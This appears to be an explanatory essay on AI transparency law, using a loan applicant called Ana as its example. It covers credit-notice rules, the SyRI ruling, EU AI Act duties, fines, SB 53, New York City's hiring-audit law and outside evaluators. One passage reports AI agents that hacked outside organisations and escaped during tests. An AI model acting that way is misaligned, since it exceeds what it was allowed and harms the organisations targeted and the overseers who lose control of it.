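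The Bureau has since become much less willing to regulate through guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for complicated models. Without active support from the Bureau, applicants would have to rely more on private lawsuits. An applicant who wins can recover actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal costs.

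An accurate notice satisfies the duty even if the reason is a bad one. The lender could give Ana "length of residence" as its reason, keep the rule, and have no further duty to her under this part of the law. The notice could still show her that a record is wrong or give her the first evidence of discrimination.

### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, a British lender needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to make a significant decision by computer alone. Now it generally needs none of these, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Ana's income, payments and address aren't in that category.

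In return, the lender must give her information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The reform also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a loan officer merely confirms the computer's answer. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and which safeguards are good enough.

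British law still lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision, and its wording is nearly the same as the EU's, but it doesn't specify how detailed the information has to be. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. A lender could therefore owe customers in Dublin and Belfast different explanations.

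### When the state keeps its reasons secret

Public bodies also have to respect constitutional and human rights, so the law can require more of them than of a private lender. The Houston teachers relied on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process when their school district used secret scores as grounds for dismissal. They complained about both justification and transparency, and the judge treated the two complaints very differently.

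The teachers argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. The judge rejected this claim because the Constitution lets a government use a crude method as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The judge allowed a trial on their other claim, that they had no fair chance to check the scores. Errors in the data or the code could have led to a teacher's dismissal, and correcting one teacher's score might have changed the scores of others, which gave the district a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

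The two sides settled in October 2017, before the trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as nobody could independently verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. The teachers got the protection they wanted without seeing the formula. But because there was no final judgment, the case leaves unclear how much information due process requires.

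A Dutch court ruled against an entire system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), because of its secrecy. SyRI combined personal data from many public bodies, including records of work, taxes, debts and benefits, to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. It produced risk reports that could lead to an investigation. The authorities didn't automatically tell people when a report was about them, so most people could not have used an individual right to an explanation even if they had one.

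Civil society organisations, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state instead. They relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with privacy only if the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. The state therefore had to justify the system.

The state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the judges couldn't confirm this without seeing the model. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance and was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It declared the law not binding, and the government didn't appeal.

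The court noted that SyRI had been used in poorer neighbourhoods and that this created a risk of bias, which nobody could rule out without more information. It didn't find that the system was inaccurate or had discriminated against anyone. Secrecy mattered because it prevented the state from meeting a duty to justify itself. Ana's lender has no comparable duty to justify its formula as a whole, so even if it can't hide its reasons, she can usually get no more than a clear account of them.

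## What can regulators enforce against those who build and use AI?

Ana benefits from her legal rights only if she uses them, which may mean years in court. A regulator can act without her. It can demand documents from her lender, or from the company that built the lender's model, and fine either one for breaking the law. But it has to prove the breach, which is much easier for some duties than for others.

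### Four duties in the EU AI Act

Four articles of the AI Act cover most of what companies must tell others about an AI system and how people must be able to control it.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Aim it mainly serves | What would prove a breach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system owes deployers outputs they can interpret, and instructions | Interpretability | Missing or false instructions, or trained staff who misread the outputs | Postponed |
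| 14 | The provider must let people oversee the system effectively | Well-placed trust | Overseers who can't notice errors or reverse them | Postponed |
| 50 | Providers and deployers must tell people about AI interaction and AI-made content | Transparency | A chatbot that poses as a person, or an unmarked AI image | In force |
| 53 | The provider of a general-purpose model owes documents to regulators, other developers and the public | Transparency | A missing document, or one that contradicts the training records | In force |

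None of these articles makes a company justify using a system. Article 27 comes closer, because it will require lenders that use AI for credit scoring to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they start. Ana's lender would have to describe who might be harmed and how it would respond, but it wouldn't have to show that counting years at an address is worth that harm.

### Outputs that a lender can interpret

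The current legal text on the European Commission's web page *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to come with instructions for use.

All of this information goes to the deployer. If Ana's lender bought its model from a software company, that company would have to inform the lender, and Ana would receive nothing under this article. If the lender built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer, so its developers would in effect be writing this information for its own loan officers.

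Parts of the duty are easy to check. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger people's rights. If a provider reports 95% accuracy, a regulator can ask for the test data and repeat the calculation. But the provider must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", and its performance on particular groups only "when appropriate". A provider whose model offers no explanations could argue that it has no such ability to describe.

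"Sufficiently transparent" is much harder to test. Suppose a regulator shows 50 trained loan officers a set of scores and asks what each score means, and they answer 70% of the questions correctly. Some mistakenly think 390 means a 39% chance of default. Article 13 sets no pass mark, so the provider could call 70% sufficient and the regulator could disagree.

### The missing standards

Technical standards are meant to settle such questions. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published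 one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

A standard for Article 13 could specify which users a provider must test, on what tasks, and how many mistakes are too many. Until one exists, each provider must decide what "sufficiently transparent" means, and regulators in different countries may reach different answers.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its preamble lists late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as reasons. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products like medical devices. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the rules without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands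 on high-risk systems.

Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. If Ana's lender starts using a model before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the lender later changes the model's design significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private lender therefore has a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

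### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In O'Neill's terms, the article is meant to promote well-placed trust among loan officers. It does not address whether Ana trusts anyone.

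*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. The choice matters because a lender could pass a checklist in an afternoon if it required only an override button in the software and a mention of automation bias in the training course.

Suppose a regulator instead gives loan officers 100 past applications, 20 of which the model got wrong. On average, they correct 5 of the 20 errors but also overturn 8 of the 80 correct decisions. That leaves 77 correct decisions (80 + 5 − 8), compared with 80 for the model alone. The lender would pass the checklist even though its oversight made decisions worse. The experiments in which people followed wrong AI advice suggest this is a realistic danger.

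Even this result might not prove that the provider broke the law. Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider could blame the lender's training. The lender, as the deployer, has a separate duty to assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority. To work out who was at fault, the regulator might have to repeat the test with better-trained officers and then with a redesigned screen.

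Legislators can write rules that are easier to check. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, a deployer generally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can look for two names in the log, although this would not show how carefully either person had examined the match.

### Telling people about AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is being used to recognise their emotions. Providers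 whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

If Ana applied for her loan through a chatbot, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI. This article wouldn't require the lender to mention the formula that scored her, because she doesn't interact with it in conversation.

Regulators should find these duties the easiest to enforce, because they can check by opening the chatbot or generating some images. Disputes are more likely over the quality of the marks, which the European Commission says must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable". If a detector recognised 990 of 1,000 original images but only 300 after cropping, the provider and the regulator could disagree about whether the mark was robust.

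Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the code is voluntary and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says companies that don't sign it must show by other, equally adequate means that they meet the marking and labelling duties. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

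The Act also separates this kind of transparency from justification. Its preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that complying with the transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that the use of a system is lawful. For example, a lender could label its chatbot correctly and still use it to discriminate.

### Documents about general-purpose models

Article 53 covers foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, different audiences receive different documents:

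- The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities can request technical documentation about how the provider trained and tested the model. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's design, its data and its energy use.
- Developers who build the model into their own systems get enough information to understand what it can and can't do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* begins the minimum list with a general description of the model.
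- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two items unless their models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", but they must still publish the summary.

If a software company built Ana's credit model on one of these, the provider would tell the company about the underlying model's limits. Ana could read only the summary of the training content, which wouldn't tell her why she scored 390.

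A regulator can easily prove that a document is missing, but to prove that a document is false, it has to compare it with the provider's records. If a provider left a large collection of pirated books out of its public summary, readers might never notice, but an employee or a copyright lawsuit could reveal the omission. The AI Office has supplied a template for the summary, so an inspector can at least check each entry, even though the requirement that it be "sufficiently detailed" sounds as vague as Article 13.

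The Parliament's briefing says that the Commission hadn't requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026 and was pointing providers to another voluntary code of practice. Providers have had to provide the documents since August 2025, although those with older models have until August 2027. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers had signed the code.

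### Fines and the first inquiry

The European Commission can, under its *Article 101*, fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds that include giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate.

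Ana's lender would face a separate scale of fines. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives the maximum as 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for breaking most duties, and 7.5 million euros or 1% for misleading an authority. The cap is the higher figure for large companies and the lower for small ones. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to somewhat larger "mid-cap" firms. With a turnover of 100 million euros, the lender could pay up to 15 million for breaching Article 13 if it counted as large, and up to 3 million if it didn't.

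The amendments also gave the AI Office powers over systems, such as many chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," its systems. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reached an answer, so a company may have to reply honestly that it doesn't know, and it could be fined for inventing an explanation.

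The AI Office can also make a "simple request" for information. The company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If a company under investigation promises to change its conduct, the AI Office can make that promise binding and fine the company for breaking it.

The Commission's first major inquiry concerns risk more than transparency. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin in December or January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

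The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies. The people who described the plans to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Either way, a misleading reply to a formal request would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove.

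### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California and New York use this approach more. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
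| Main target | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models | The same |
| What they must publish | A policy for managing catastrophic risks | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
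| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

A model counts as one of the largest if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip performing a quadrillion calculations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, so developers use many thousands of chips at once. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Neither law comes close to covering Ana's lender.

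SB 53 lists topics that the policy must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is too dangerous and what it does then. But the law doesn't set that threshold, so the attorney general can't sue a developer merely because its policy is weak. The developer can also change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

What it can't do is publish one thing and do another. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own policies and for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they manage it. Suppose a developer's policy promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. To prove a breach, the attorney general needs only three pieces of evidence:

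1. the published promise
2. the date on which the developer released a model
3. internal records showing that it hadn't run the test by then

Nobody has to agree on how safe the model was. If the developer had also announced that the model passed every test in the policy, that would be false too.

In O'Neill's terms, these laws target deception more than secrecy. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later discover that a redaction hid something else. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, and they may be the only people who know that a test never took place.

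A rule against false statements gives companies a reason to be vague. Instead of "we test every model before release", a company can write "we test models where we consider it appropriate", which can almost never turn out to be false. SB 53 limits this by requiring developers to address the topics it lists, but they can still choose cautious wording. SB 53 also excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Its $1 million penalty is small for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, at most 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be at least $15 million for the same developers.

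Ordinary consumer law works in a similar way and covers smaller companies. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing. It could make this case because Workado had published a specific figure. If the company had called its detector "highly reliable", the agency would have had to argue about what that meant.

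### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 mandates disclosure but lets companies decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent audit before using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

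impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to publish this figure but doesn't have to reach any particular value, justify the gap or stop using the tool. A rejected candidate might sue under discrimination law because of a poor ratio, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

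Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in their 2024 study *Null Compliance* by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't measure compliance, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published nothing had no such tool, had decided that its tool fell outside the law, or was breaking it.

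The city's own enforcement did little to resolve it. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's consumer and worker protection department, which had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors didn't prove that these were violations, but the department, which relied on complaints, was clearly missing cases worth investigating.

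Candidates seldom know that a tool rejected them, so few complain. If the employer breaks the law by not telling them, they also lack the information they need to report it. The fines are $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for a later one, but they can add up because each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The city could fix part of this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, even if only to declare that it uses no such tool. Failing to file would then be a breach, and the department could check a sample of the filed statements against the employers' software contracts.

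### Evaluators inside AI companies

A regulator can compare a company's statements with its conduct only if someone can see the conduct. Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, an arrangement that resembles O'Neill's intelligent accountability.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

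| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | The European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The company's decision | Agreements with the company | Law |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | It can demand access to evaluate a model |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | It must protect confidential information |
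| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The Commission decides, subject to the courts |

In its first results from such access, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The access was valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered the understatement from published documents. Its value for enforcement is limited, though, because an understatement isn't necessarily a false statement in law.

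However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but even a redaction with a narrow purpose can remove what readers most need to check a conclusion. Readers can see that METR disagreed with the company, but they have to take METR's word for why.

Almost all of this is voluntary. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them if it dislikes a report. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism, though METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR did not.

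Existing law can make parts of such arrangements binding. If a large developer promises outside evaluation in its published safety policy, SB 53 requires it to carry out that evaluation for as long as the promise stands. The EU's code of practice also calls for signatories to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. Neither requires a company to give outsiders the same access as employees or to let them publish whatever they find.

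A law could go further by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and rule on disputed redactions. The AI Office can already appoint independent experts to help it supervise the systems under its control, but what they learn may stay confidential. Voluntary arrangements currently lead to more published findings, but evaluators are more certain to get access under compulsory ones.

### Why a law can't require trust

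*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, claims that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". A law can make companies keep accurate records, submit to tests and tell the truth. These measures may give people good reasons for trust, but the law can't make anyone respond to those reasons.

The public can't have a legal duty to trust AI, because people can't form an attitude on command. A government could make everyone file their taxes through an AI system, but that would only force them to rely on it, and many would still check the results or resent the system.

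It would not make sense to put the duty on companies either. If regulators fined every lender trusted by fewer than 60% of applicants, Ana's lender could avoid the fine by correcting its records or by buying advertisements, and the advertisements might well be cheaper. A regulator that wants lenders to deserve trust would do better to audit their records and fine them for errors.
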